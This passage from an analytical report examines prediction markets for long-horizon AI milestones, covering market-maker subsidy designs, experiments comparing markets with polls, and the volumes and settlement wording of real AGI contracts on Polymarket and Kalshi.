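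Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, extended the method to many other patterns of price movement. They treat the pool's losses to fast traders as the subsidy for correcting the price, and ask when and at what prices the sponsor pays it. The opening price and b determine the LMSR's expected total cost, but a sponsor may prefer to spend more of it early, when a decision is still open. They show how to adjust the liquidity over time so that expected losses follow any chosen schedule, if the sponsor has enough cash at the start. They also note that a sponsor who values information more at some prices could use a less uniform design.

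A sponsor can't use these models to decide how to handle a distant settlement date, though. *pm-AMM* assumes that the price equals the probability and leaves out traders' preference for having money sooner. The 2026 paper assumes zero interest rates. A sponsor who follows a schedule that looks ideal under these assumptions could spend the early budget at prices nobody wants to correct.

Two other designs from 2026 try to adjust to the traders who turn up. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) combines several market makers with different values of b into one. After each trade, the program shifts weight among them to balance how much trades move the price against how much it might have to pay out. Unlike the 2010 design, it can become shallower again when conditions change. Traders could otherwise exploit the changes in the formula,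 so a fee covers the cost of switching. The worst-case loss remains bounded. The evidence that the design adapts well comes from simulations.

*Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recover the subsidy. If noise traders mostly buy one side, as fans of a team might, the operator can charge a fee on that side only. In the paper's main simulated example, this reduced the number of traders needed to recover the sponsor's money by about 23%, compared with charging both sides equally. The sponsor still has to put up b ln 2 in advance and may not recover it.

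The model measures how many informed traders the fees drive away, but not how the fees affect the price. A fee on YES alone makes it less profitable to correct a price that is too low. A sponsor of an AI contract that resolves far in the future also can't rely on noise traders, who mostly prefer bets that resolve sooner.

### Why large platforms use order books

Prediction markets with heavy trading have mostly abandoned automated market makers or never used them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists the Iowa Electronic Markets, Intrade and Kalshi as order-book exchanges, and notes that Polymarket started with an automated market maker before switching to an order book. Exchanges for trading one cryptocurrency against another moved from order books to automated market makers.

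One reason is how each system responds to public news. Suppose an announcement raises the chance of an event from 50% to 60%. Traders with offers in an order book can cancel them and post new ones, so the price can change without a trade. An LMSR with a b of $1,000 stays at 50 cents until somebody buys. The fastest buyer expects to make $20 of the sponsor's money by reacting quickly, without doing any of the research the sponsor wanted to pay for.

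The subsidy also becomes expensive for a platform with many markets. At a b of $1,000, opening 10,000 yes-or-no markets puts up to $6.9 million at risk. An order book costs the platform much less because other people provide the offers, and only at prices where they expect to profit. *Who Aggregates Information?* gives this as the main reason platforms prefer order books, although the theoretical case for automated market makers as a way to gather information is better developed.

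If an order book is empty, a sponsor can pay people to post offers, as some exchanges do through reward programs. Human market makers can respond to news and stop quoting a price that is obviously wrong. They also have a reason to study the question, because better-informed traders will take their money if they don't. But the sponsor is paying for offers rather than information, and the offers may disappear when they are most useful. *Who Aggregates Information?* reports that market makers on Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts sharply reduce the size of their offers when a contract is about to end and the result is still in doubt. An LMSR keeps quoting, and its sponsor pays traders for moving the price in the right direction.

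Paying traders to post offers doesn't automatically solve the problem of locked-up money either. A payment of 4% a year could compensate a trader for the cash behind his offers while they wait. But if the payment stops when someone accepts an offer, both traders then hold contracts until settlement without compensation. The order book would contain more offers, but the no-trade band would be as wide as before. To narrow the band, the sponsor has to pay people for holding contracts as well as for posting offers.

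Automated market makers have a clearer advantage on questions with many possible answers, such as which company will be first to reach an AI milestone. An LMSR calculates all the prices together, so they always add up to a dollar. Order-book exchanges usually run a separate yes-or-no market for each answer. *Who Aggregates Information?* examined 16,036 such questions on Polymarket and found that buying YES on every answer cost roughly 4 cents more each time the number of answers doubled. Nearly all of the increase came from the gap between the midpoint and the lowest offer to sell, which a buyer pays in each market. About half of the increase also appeared when the researchers bundled unrelated markets, so much of the extra cost comes from trading in more order books.

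A platform could offer both an automated market maker and a system where traders post their own offers. *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade in Prediction Markets* combines the two, describing the market maker as a subsidy that gets trading started and the offers as a way for traders to wait for a better price. In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?*, the two systems attract different people. Traders who post offers protect themselves by quoting prices that informed traders won't accept, and they profit from casual bettors. Informed traders go to the LMSR, which accepts every trade at its quoted price. This suits a sponsor who is paying for information, but not a platform that wants to make money from the LMSR. The paper's trading data don't include an automated market maker, so they can't show whether traders would divide this way.

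Aldridge thinks an automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few traders and unnecessary once there are enough. If so, the success of order books in sports and elections, where traders are plentiful, is weak evidence about what would work for a distant AI milestone. An LMSR could guarantee the first analyst a price to trade against, but she will move that price only part of the way to her own estimate unless her money earns a competitive return until settlement.

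## Controlled experiments: interest, few traders, and markets against polls

In a real market, nobody knows what the price should have been. If a contract trades at 15 cents and the event doesn't happen, the right price might have been 15 cents, 5 or 30. An experimenter can get around this by setting the event's probability herself and comparing the price with it. Or she can give two groups the same questions, have one trade and the other state probabilities, and see which forecasts more accurately over a few hundred events.

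### A two-year market with simulated traders

Maresca ran 400 markets in which every trader was a copy of GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Each market had ten traders, each with $10,000 of imaginary money. A prompt told five of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other five that they had a medium tolerance. Maresca had dropped low-tolerance traders because they rarely bet in trial runs.

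The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, but the traders didn't know this. Theory predicts large errors at these extremes. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws at the true probability. For example, a trader who saw 12 successes estimated the chance at 6.4%. The ten traders then bought and sold YES and NO contracts through an order book for ten rounds, and stated a probability in each round. Afterward, they divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one modeled on the US stock market.

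Half of the markets settled after four days, too soon for the other investments to matter. The rest settled after two years, over which the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one an average of 20%. In half of each group, contracts also earned interest at the safe rate, based on their market value when trading ended. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
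|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Volume | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Spread in the last round | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |

Without interest, the two-year horizon drove most of the money out of the market. The spread doubled, although volume fell by only 11%. But the last price was on average only 0.72 points further from the truth than in the four-day markets. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to fit the experiment had predicted a bias of about 6 points.

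Interest brought most of the money back, and volume rose above its level in the four-day markets. It also cut the horizon's effect on accuracy from 0.72 points to 0.12. It had little effect on the spread in the last round, which stayed more than a cent wider than in the four-day markets.

The finding about participation is much firmer than the one about accuracy. The 83% comes from an improvement of 0.60 points, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. The accuracy finding also depends on using the price of the last trade. With the bid-ask midpoint instead, the horizon added only 0.40 points of error, and both that increase and the improvement from interest could be due to chance.

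### Why was the error so small?

Maresca suggests that earlier studies overstated the problem. Page and Clemen had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points on Intrade for contracts more than 100 days from settlement, but distant events are also harder to predict, so some of the apparent mispricing may be ordinary uncertainty. This is a fair point about Intrade, but it doesn't explain the gap between the simulation and the 6-point prediction, because that prediction already assumes traders with the same 200 draws.

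The traders' willingness to accept poor returns may explain more. In the two-year markets without interest on an event with a 5% chance, the average price of YES was about 7.8 cents if every error was toward 50%, so NO cost about 92.2 cents. Someone who buys NO at that price and holds it until settlement expects to make 3% over two years, while the safe asset pays a guaranteed 8%. If some errors went the other way, NO cost more and its expected return was even lower. Yet the traders finished with 17% of their wealth in contracts, and most of that must have been in NO, since a NO contract was worth about twelve times as much as a YES. If they had all insisted on matching the safe asset's return, nobody would have bought NO at these prices.

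They also made large bets. In the session that Maresca prints as an example, one trader ended up with 56,257 YES contracts priced at 6 cents each, about 35% of its wealth. A trader with log utility would stake that much at that price only if she put the chance at about 39%. Traders in the four-day markets put an average of three quarters of their wealth into a single contract, which few human investors would do. Maresca argues that language models behave more rationally than people in many economic experiments, so they should react more strongly to the return on other investments. Their holdings in the two-year markets suggest that this isn't always true.

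The simulated markets also had no wrong price to correct, because each opened with an empty order book and the traders could post their first offers near their own estimates. If there had been an error of several cents, it could have persisted, since with an outside return of 8% over two years, the no-trade band for a 5% event extends up to 12 cents. A real market on an AI milestone might open at 50 cents, or enthusiasts might push it to 12 after an exciting product launch. Seeing whether anyone would then bring the price back down would be a different and probably harder test of the theory.

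Even the four-day markets did surprisingly badly, with a last price that was off by 2.0 points. If each trader had applied Bayes' rule to her own 200 draws, starting with no opinion, her estimate would have been off by about 1.3 points on average, and the average of all ten estimates would have been off by about half a point. The error grew as trading went on in all four kinds of market, so the traders would have produced a better forecast by stating their first estimates instead of trading.

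The simulation isolates the effect of locked-up money by leaving out most of the other problems with AI markets. All the traders had equally good evidence, so none had to fear betting against an insider. No news arrived after the draws, and no trader needed cash during the two years or wanted it for a bet that would settle sooner. The outcome was undisputed and didn't change what a dollar was worth.

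Real markets couldn't yet provide a better test when Maresca's paper came out in February 2026. Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so no contract lasting more than about a year and a half had run from start to finish under the new rules.

### Three traders and eight outcomes

A market on a distant AI milestone may have only a few serious traders, and a question such as which company will reach it first, or in which year, may have many possible answers. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested a small version of this situation on students at Caltech. The students worked in groups of three, had no experience with the task, and earned about $35 each.

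In the easy task, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw two to four flips, and the group had to estimate the chance of heads. The hard task used three coins, so there were eight possible outcomes. The students knew how often each coin landed heads, and that two of the coins tended to match, but not which coin was in which position. Each student saw three to seven flips of all three coins.

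The groups used four methods to pool what they knew:

- An order book, with a separate contract for each outcome.
- Pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, where the people who bet on the winner share the pot.
- Hanson's LMSR, which let a student change all the probabilities in a single move.
- An iterated poll, in which the students stated probabilities for every outcome, saw the group's average, and revised their answers, for five rounds in all.

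In the poll, every student received the same payment, based on the group's last average. In the hard task, the payment in dollars was the natural logarithm of eight times the probability that this average gave to the outcome that occurred. If that probability was 32%, each student received 94 cents, and if it was below 12.5%, each student lost money.

The experimenters compared each group's result with the forecast a perfect statistician would make after seeing everyone's flips. In the table, lower errors are better, and the prior is the forecast someone could calculate from the description of the coins alone.

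| Method | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | How often it beat the prior, eight outcomes | How often it moved the wrong way, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% | 41% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% | 30% |
| LMSR | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% | 22% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% | 9% |

With two outcomes, the order book and the poll were about equally good and the LMSR did worst, though the differences could be due to chance. With eight outcomes, the order book did worst, and in 32 attempts it never beat the prior given in the instructions. The poll had the lowest error, but its lead over the LMSR could be due to chance. *Prediction Markets*, the article that followed in 2010, also reports that the poll outperformed the order book when information was complex.

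Three people couldn't keep track of eight contracts, which was part of the problem. Trades per minute fell from 5.0 with two outcomes to 2.6 with eight, and 46% of the trades with eight outcomes were in the two most active contracts. The chance of three tails was 32% whichever position each coin was in, so private information couldn't change it, and any trader could have calculated it and corrected the price. The order book still priced it less accurately than any other method did.

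The students also had reasons to hide what they knew. In the order book, a trader can push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then trade against them. Healy and colleagues identified 14 students who moved away from the best forecast and later toward it in the order book, compared with five under the LMSR and three in the poll, where everyone's payment depended on the same average. Some of the 14 may have been confused and not trying to mislead anyone.

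Averaging protected the poll from a single bad answer. Under the LMSR, the last person to move sets the price, so one confused student could ruin the forecast. The poll and the LMSR were also subsidized, by about 35 cents per student per question in the hard task. Pari-mutuel betting had no subsidy, and nobody bet in 9 of the 32 hard periods.

This is good evidence against using an ordinary order book for a complicated question with three traders. It is weaker evidence for the poll, since each method had only four groups per task and even the poll usually did worse than the prior. The poll also might not work with more people. Changing an answer by 10 points moves the average by 3.3 points in a group of three but by only 0.03 in a group of 300, which leaves each student almost no financial reason to think hard. The sponsor's bill also grows with the group because the sponsor pays everyone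 in full, whereas an LMSR's maximum cost stays the same however many people trade.

### How to score a forecast

A larger poll needs to reward people individually, usually by their Brier scores. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for YES and NO, which doubles these scores, so results from different studies aren't always comparable.

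Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports r. Her expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right is the unavoidable penalty for uncertainty. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than her belief, and it is zero when r equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic rule behind the LMSR.

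The formula also shows why the Brier score is a poor guide to forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who always says 1% will score worse than one who always says 5% by an average of only 0.0016 per question. That gap would reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling out luck, only after about 475 independent questions. The logarithmic rule penalizes the overconfident forecaster more, but it would still take about 300 questions to reach that minimum.

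Scores do at least let people measure how much better one method is than another. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sports and film events. They thought others had paid too little attention to the size of the markets' advantage. But they couldn't assign people to a method, so they compared different crowds as well as different methods.

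### A tournament with random assignment

A forecasting competition among five university groups allowed a cleaner comparison. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, it covered 500 questions, such as whether certain leaders would stay in power and which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a given date. The University of Pennsylvania's team won, and ran an experiment with some of its forecasters.

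Over two seasons, the team randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to order-book markets or prediction polls to forecast 261 events. Traders competed for a place in an earnings ranking. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on their Brier scores, which gave them a personal reason to be accurate that Caltech's students lacked.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports that in both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls' forecasts. But when the researchers used a statistical formula to combine the teams' answers, the polls were more accurate than the markets. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

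The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and it recalibrated the result to correct for systematic over- or underconfidence. A market does something like this weighting automatically, because its price responds to the latest trades and people who have traded well have more money to trade with. A plain average gives a careless guess from two months ago the same weight as a good forecaster's update from this morning, so it isn't surprising that it did worse.

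The average of well-informed people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, and recalibration can make it more accurate by moving it further away. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would say 93%. If the three had instead read the same article, 70% would be right, so the size of the adjustment has to be based on experience with similar questions.

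The polls' advantage over the markets was largest early in long-running questions. This fits the theory that traders neglect distant events, but doesn't prove it. A trader who locks up money in a tournament gives up other bets there, rather than interest at a bank. The markets may also have had too few early trades to produce a sensible price, whereas a poll produces a forecast as soon as people respond.

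Random assignment means that the polls didn't win by attracting better forecasters. The experiment also left out the superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, whose combined predictions beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%, according to Penn Today. But the forecasters in the winning polls also worked in teams, and a formula corrected their answers afterward. Traders might do better too if they could discuss a question with 14 colleagues, and one could recalibrate a market's prices in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows that polls with teamwork and recalibration beat an ordinary market, but not that stating a probability is better than trading on it.

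Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) came closer to that comparison in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by having the same people trade on geopolitical events and report their beliefs directly. The study found that combining these reports with market prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the reports contained information that prices didn't reflect.

That is no surprise, since a purchase doesn't show how far the buyer's belief is above the price, and someone who doesn't trade because their belief is too close to the price reveals nothing. An exchange could recover some of this information at very little cost by asking visitors for a probability before showing them the order book.

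### From months to decades

For geopolitical questions that settle within months, the tournament is strong evidence that a well-run poll can match or beat an order-book market. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, said roughly the same in Penn Almanac, writing that a tournament can deliver "just as much" as a market. A government agency that wants such forecasts can therefore run a poll instead of asking people to bet.

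The case for polls is much weaker for questions about AI in the 2030s, because the formula that made polls beat markets relies on questions that have already resolved. Researchers can't tell who deserves extra weight on ten-year forecasts until ten years have passed. They could use people's records on short-term questions instead, but someone who is good at predicting next month's model releases may have no special insight into whether AI will do all the work of a human researcher by 2035. The right amount of recalibration could also differ. If everyone's view of 2035 rests on the same few trends and essays, pushing the average forecast away from 50% would make it less accurate.

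Repeating the tournament with 261 ten-year questions on AI would not solve the problem either, even if the experimenter were willing to wait, because many of the answers would depend on how fast AI progresses. A single breakthrough could settle a hundred of them in the same direction, and whichever method happened to have the crowd more optimistic about AI progress would appear better. The tournament might provide little more evidence than a few independent questions would, far short of the hundreds needed to judge forecasts of a 5% risk.

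Simulations avoid the wait, because an experimenter can write "ten years" in a prompt as easily as "two". They could show how model traders respond to a longer horizon or a higher interest rate. But the experimenter has to supply the traders' evidence, and 200 clean draws from the true probability are very different from the evidence anyone has about AI in 2035.

The effect of interest on market thinness is easier to study. Maresca suggests field experiments that vary the interest paid on real exchanges, but notes practical and ethical obstacles. An exchange could choose half of its long-dated AI contracts at random and pay interest only on those. It would know within weeks whether they had attracted more money and narrower spreads than the rest, but it would take years to find out whether their prices were more accurate.

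## What real-money AI markets show: volumes, wording and insiders

Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI, but few people trade them. By 11 June 2026, 504 traders had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would make the announcement before 2027, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Other AI contracts on Polymarket attracted far more trading.

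| Polymarket contract, 11 June 2026 | Days to the deadline | Price of YES | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | 19 | 85¢ | $1,820,000 |
| Alibaba has the best AI model at the end of June | 19 | about 0¢ | $634,000 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by 15 June | 4 | 4¢ | $225,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 203 | 12¢ to 13¢ | $78,000 |

Five days later, the volume on Anthropic's contract had reached $2.08 million. The increase was more than three times the AGI contract's lifetime volume. Markets on model releases can be even larger. The Information reported that bets on one new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million.

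A contract can draw high volume even when its question is uninteresting. Hardly anyone thought Alibaba would have the best model, yet the contract on it drew eight times as much volume as the one on AGI. Some of that volume presumably came from people betting against Alibaba to collect a small, quick return on a near-certainty.

The AGI contract differs from the others in subject as well as in horizon, so the table can't show how much the wait matters. A better comparison comes from a market on one event with several deadlines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and Polymarket opened contracts that day on whether he would return. Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* gives these figures for 14 November:

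| Deadline | Volume | Bid for YES | Ask for YES | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | $193,839 | 4.7¢ | 6.8¢ | 2.1¢ |
| 31 December 2026 | $220,880 | 9.9¢ | 11.8¢ | 1.9¢ |
| 31 December 2027 | $38,954 | 30¢ | 31¢ | 1¢ |

The contract that ran a year longer than the December 2026 one drew less than a fifth as much volume, although it gave people the most to disagree about. That fits the theory that traders avoid long waits. But the longer contract also had the narrowest spread of the three, so low volume doesn't always come with a wide spread. These figures cover only one market in its first two days, when many of the traders had probably come because of the news.

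### Eleven trades in six days

Struct also lists eleven trades in the AGI contract in the six days before 11 June, covering 329 contracts. Six were purchases, totaling about $46.

In the other five, one person sold YES while another sold NO. This reverses the creation of a pair of contracts, so Polymarket takes the pair back and returns the dollar behind it. These five trades canceled 186 contracts and none of the eleven created a new one, so open interest was falling with more than half a year to go.

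Two accounts kept the market open, and one or the other took part in every trade. The account cheesymm sold YES at 13 cents, while Drunken-Mentat sold NO at 88 cents, which is the same as bidding 12 cents for YES. The 1-cent spread depended on these two accounts, and either could have left at any time. Someone who saw only that spread and the count of 504 traders could easily have thought the market was healthy.

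The price also moved surprisingly little. In 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. By June 2026, almost half the year had passed without an announcement, but Polymarket's price was still 12 to 13 cents. If the chance of an announcement had been the same every month, a 13% chance over the year would have shrunk to about 7% for the second half. Traders may have become more optimistic because AI was advancing quickly, or perhaps nobody thought the price was worth correcting.

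The reward for correcting it was small. An analyst who thought the true chance was 5% could have bought NO at 88 cents for an expected return of 8% in under seven months, much better than Treasury bills. But Struct put the contract's liquidity at $9,139. Even if half of that had been available at 88 cents, a generous assumption, she could have expected to make only about $360.

An earlier contract, on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025, attracted more money, with $358,000 in volume and about 1,000 traders over its whole life, according to Struct. Some late trades had little to do with AI. One trader sold 1,750 NO contracts at 99.9 cents, giving up $1.75 to get about $1,750 back before settlement.

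### What the prices imply for each year

Kalshi lists AGI contracts with several deadlines, and the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare offers them to its users. In April 2026, Solflare's page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices of 15 cents for an announcement of AGI by OpenAI before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030. In June, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed higher prices for an announcement by any company, at 64 cents for one before 2029, 71 cents before 2030 and 73 cents before 2031.

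The prices rise with the deadline, as they should, since an announcement before 2030 is also before 2031, but the sizes of the increases are strange. Read as probabilities, the June prices imply a 34% chance per year through 2028 that some company announces AGI. If none has yet done so, the chance is 19% in 2029 and only 7% in 2030. The April prices for OpenAI alone imply about 13% a year from 2027 through 2029. It would be odd if OpenAI had a 13% chance of announcing AGI in 2029 while all companies together had a 7% chance a year later.

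Although some traders may believe that companies that haven't claimed AGI by 2030 never will, a simpler explanation for the low last price is that nobody gains much by correcting it. If the 19% chance continued through 2030, the last contract would be worth 77 cents before discounting for the wait, so a buyer at 73 cents would expect to make about 5% over four and a half years. Kalshi pays interest on positions, which improves that return, but traders had traded only a few thousand dollars of the 2030 contract by mid-2026, so a skilled trader would still have had little to win.

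Sometimes a later deadline trades below an earlier one. A trader can then buy YES on the later deadline and NO on the earlier one, and at least one of them must pay a dollar. This guarantees a profit only if the two together cost less than a dollar. Suppose a site displays 64% for the earlier deadline and 61% for the later, and both contracts have a 6-cent spread. At the asking prices, NO on the earlier costs 39 cents and YES on the later costs 64, for a total of $1.03, so the trade does not guarantee a profit.

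Even a real price gap may not be worth trading on. If the pair cost 97 cents and the earlier deadline were two and a half years away, the guaranteed profit would be 3 cents, while the same money in Treasury bills at 4% would earn about 10 cents. The contracts also have to cover the same announcements. Kalshi's "any company" rules count only announcements made after the market opens, so if the markets for two deadlines opened on different days, an announcement in between would count only in the one that opened first.

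A market's displayed percentage can differ from the prices at which people can trade. On 4 November 2026, when Anthropic had filed to go public but hadn't yet sold shares, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave three figures for the most likely range, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion: 62.8% (almost exactly the bid), 65.5% (near the midpoint between bid and ask) and 68% (the ask). For a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, the displayed chance was 7%, but a buyer had to pay 11.1 cents and a seller could get only 3.2.

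That market had eight possible outcomes, including no sale of shares. Buying one YES contract on every outcome would have cost $1.14 in total and paid $1, while buying one NO contract on every outcome would have cost $7.12 and paid $7. For the three ranges between $1.50 trillion and $2.25 trillion, traders whose estimates were two points above or below the displayed percentage could not have profited from the difference. Quotes on the least likely outcomes were much closer to the displayed percentages.

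### An announcement is not a capability

These AGI contracts all pay if a company makes an announcement, regardless of what an AI system can do. Companies have their own reasons to make or withhold one.

Let g be the chance that a company builds AGI before the deadline, a the chance of an announcement if one does, and f the chance of an announcement if none does. Leaving aside interest and the changing worth of a dollar, the contract should trade at

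price = ga + (1 − g)f

The market price for an announcement of AGI by any company before 2030 is 71 cents. The chance of AGI implied by that price depends heavily on how likely a false announcement would be if no company had built AGI. Suppose a company that had built AGI would announce it 90% of the time. If the chance of a false announcement is 10%, the implied chance of AGI is 76%. If companies are eager to claim AGI whether or not they have it, and the chance of a false announcement is 60%, the implied chance of AGI is only 37%.

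Traders do seem to expect announcements to come early. The Information reported that traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, gave even odds that AGI would arise before 2036. About half a year later, Kalshi's traders put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 71%. The comparison is rough because AI had advanced in the meantime and the two crowds are different. But the difference is large and in the direction one would expect if f is high.

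The incentives to announce AGI can also change while the technology stays the same. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave a declaration of AGI contractual consequences. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that this no longer applied, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use freely. If so, the price of a contract that pays out if OpenAI announces AGI should have risen when the agreement changed, even if traders had learned nothing new about AI.

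Product contracts have a similar weakness. Polymarket's contract on the release of GPT-6 pays if OpenAI makes a product with that name available to the general public, or one that people recognize as the successor to GPT-5. It excludes anything labeled GPT-5.5 or similar, according to Struct's copy of the rules. OpenAI names its models, so the contract is partly a bet on branding. The outcome also depends on who can use the product. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, only a limited set of organizations had access, and paying ChatGPT users had to wait. A trader who knew the launch date could still have lost a bet that the public would have the model that day.

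Contracts on which company has the best AI model settle against a ranking, so they measure something real but narrow. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported on 13 October that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's president had suggested that the company's newest model might be the first AGI. Traders could have agreed with him and still bet against OpenAI, because a model can do a great deal of work without coming first in a particular ranking.

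An exchange can write a contract on a capability instead. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), a register kept by the US regulator of such exchanges, lists a Kalshi contract on whether any AI model will score above a given level on ARC-AGI-2 before a given date. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Anyone can compare a score with a threshold, so the contract should cause fewer disputes. But a system might solve the puzzles and still be unable to do most jobs. Someone who wants to know when AI will do all the work of a human researcher would need several such contracts and an argument connecting them to that question.

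Markets can also offer contracts on AI's effects. In August 2026, PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, and the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com launched contracts on disruption by AI. A contract settled by official employment figures would avoid this problem, but one on whether companies blame AI for layoffs would again pay based on what companies choose to announce.

Astral Codex Ten lists many questions that prediction markets ought to answer, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned. Scott Alexander thinks the problems of long horizons and unclear settlement may be solvable, but that exchanges have little reason to work on them when sports betting is so profitable. Careful wording takes effort, and small contracts don't pay for much of it. Polymarket had collected $71 in fees by June on a contract that drew $78,000.

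### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The launch of GPT-6 Astra tested the wording of all these contracts. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman's other remarks vary in how firmly they claim that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there." Fortune (2026) reports that he considered it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI model, and that he thought AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than all at once. In the report that Siegler quotes, someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman didn't say yes,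 and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

Reporters disagreed about whether Brockman, OpenAI's president, had declared AGI. The Next Web wrote that he thought AGI had arrived. Gizmodo described the company as "not quite declaring AGI" and recalled that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the term not very useful. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that Brockman called the release the beginning of the AGI era, which is different from saying that OpenAI has built AGI.

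| Contract | What has to happen | Does the remark qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguably |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, verified from OpenAI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially announces AGI and explicitly states that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed it | Almost certainly not |

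The case for YES is strongest on Polymarket. A company's president is an official representative, and "I think we're there" can reasonably be taken to mean that OpenAI has created AGI. Under the rules, official information is the main source, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count. But Brockman was giving his own opinion, he declined a direct invitation to make it formal, and there was no consensus in the reporting.

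ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that compares contracts' rules, classes the Polymarket contract as relying on several sources with no way to break a tie between them. The contract settles through a system called UMA. An approved person proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it, in which case holders of UMA's digital token vote. A trader who bought YES at 13 cents was therefore betting both on what OpenAI would say and on how the proposer and any voters would interpret it.

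Kalshi's "any company" rules are much stricter. They exclude statements about systems that are "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" unless the company also states explicitly that it has reached AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" isn't an explicit claim to have reached it. "I think we're there" comes closer, but it is one executive's opinion and doesn't specify what OpenAI has reached. Kalshi's older contract on OpenAI has a single sentence of rules, which doesn't define an announcement but does require verification from OpenAI. A remark to reporters is weak evidence of the company's official position.

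It isn't clear whether anybody asked either exchange to pay out on the remark, or how far it moved the prices. But under their rules, the two exchanges could settle what looks like the same bet in opposite ways. Someone who bought NO on Polymarket and YES on Kalshi to profit from a price difference could lose both bets if an ambiguous announcement satisfied only Polymarket's rules. The opposite pair is safer. Suppose YES costs 13 cents on Polymarket and NO costs 85 cents on Kalshi, for a total of 98 cents. Any announcement that satisfies Kalshi's rules should also satisfy Polymarket's, so the pair should pay at least a dollar, and it pays two dollars if only Polymarket accepts the announcement.

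A stricter rule makes settlement more predictable but doesn't make the price more informative about AI. Under Kalshi's wording, the outcome depends on whether an executive uses a particular verb, so Brockman could have settled the market in September by answering yes to a reporter's question.

### Evidence of insider trading

An employee who sees a draft announcement knows how a contract on it will settle, and a few AI employees do seem to have bet on what they knew. The strength of the evidence varies widely. OpenAI dismissed an employee over bets on prediction markets. The company could compare the bets with what the employee knew, but no court has tested its finding. Prosecutors have charged a Google engineer but still have to prove the allegation.

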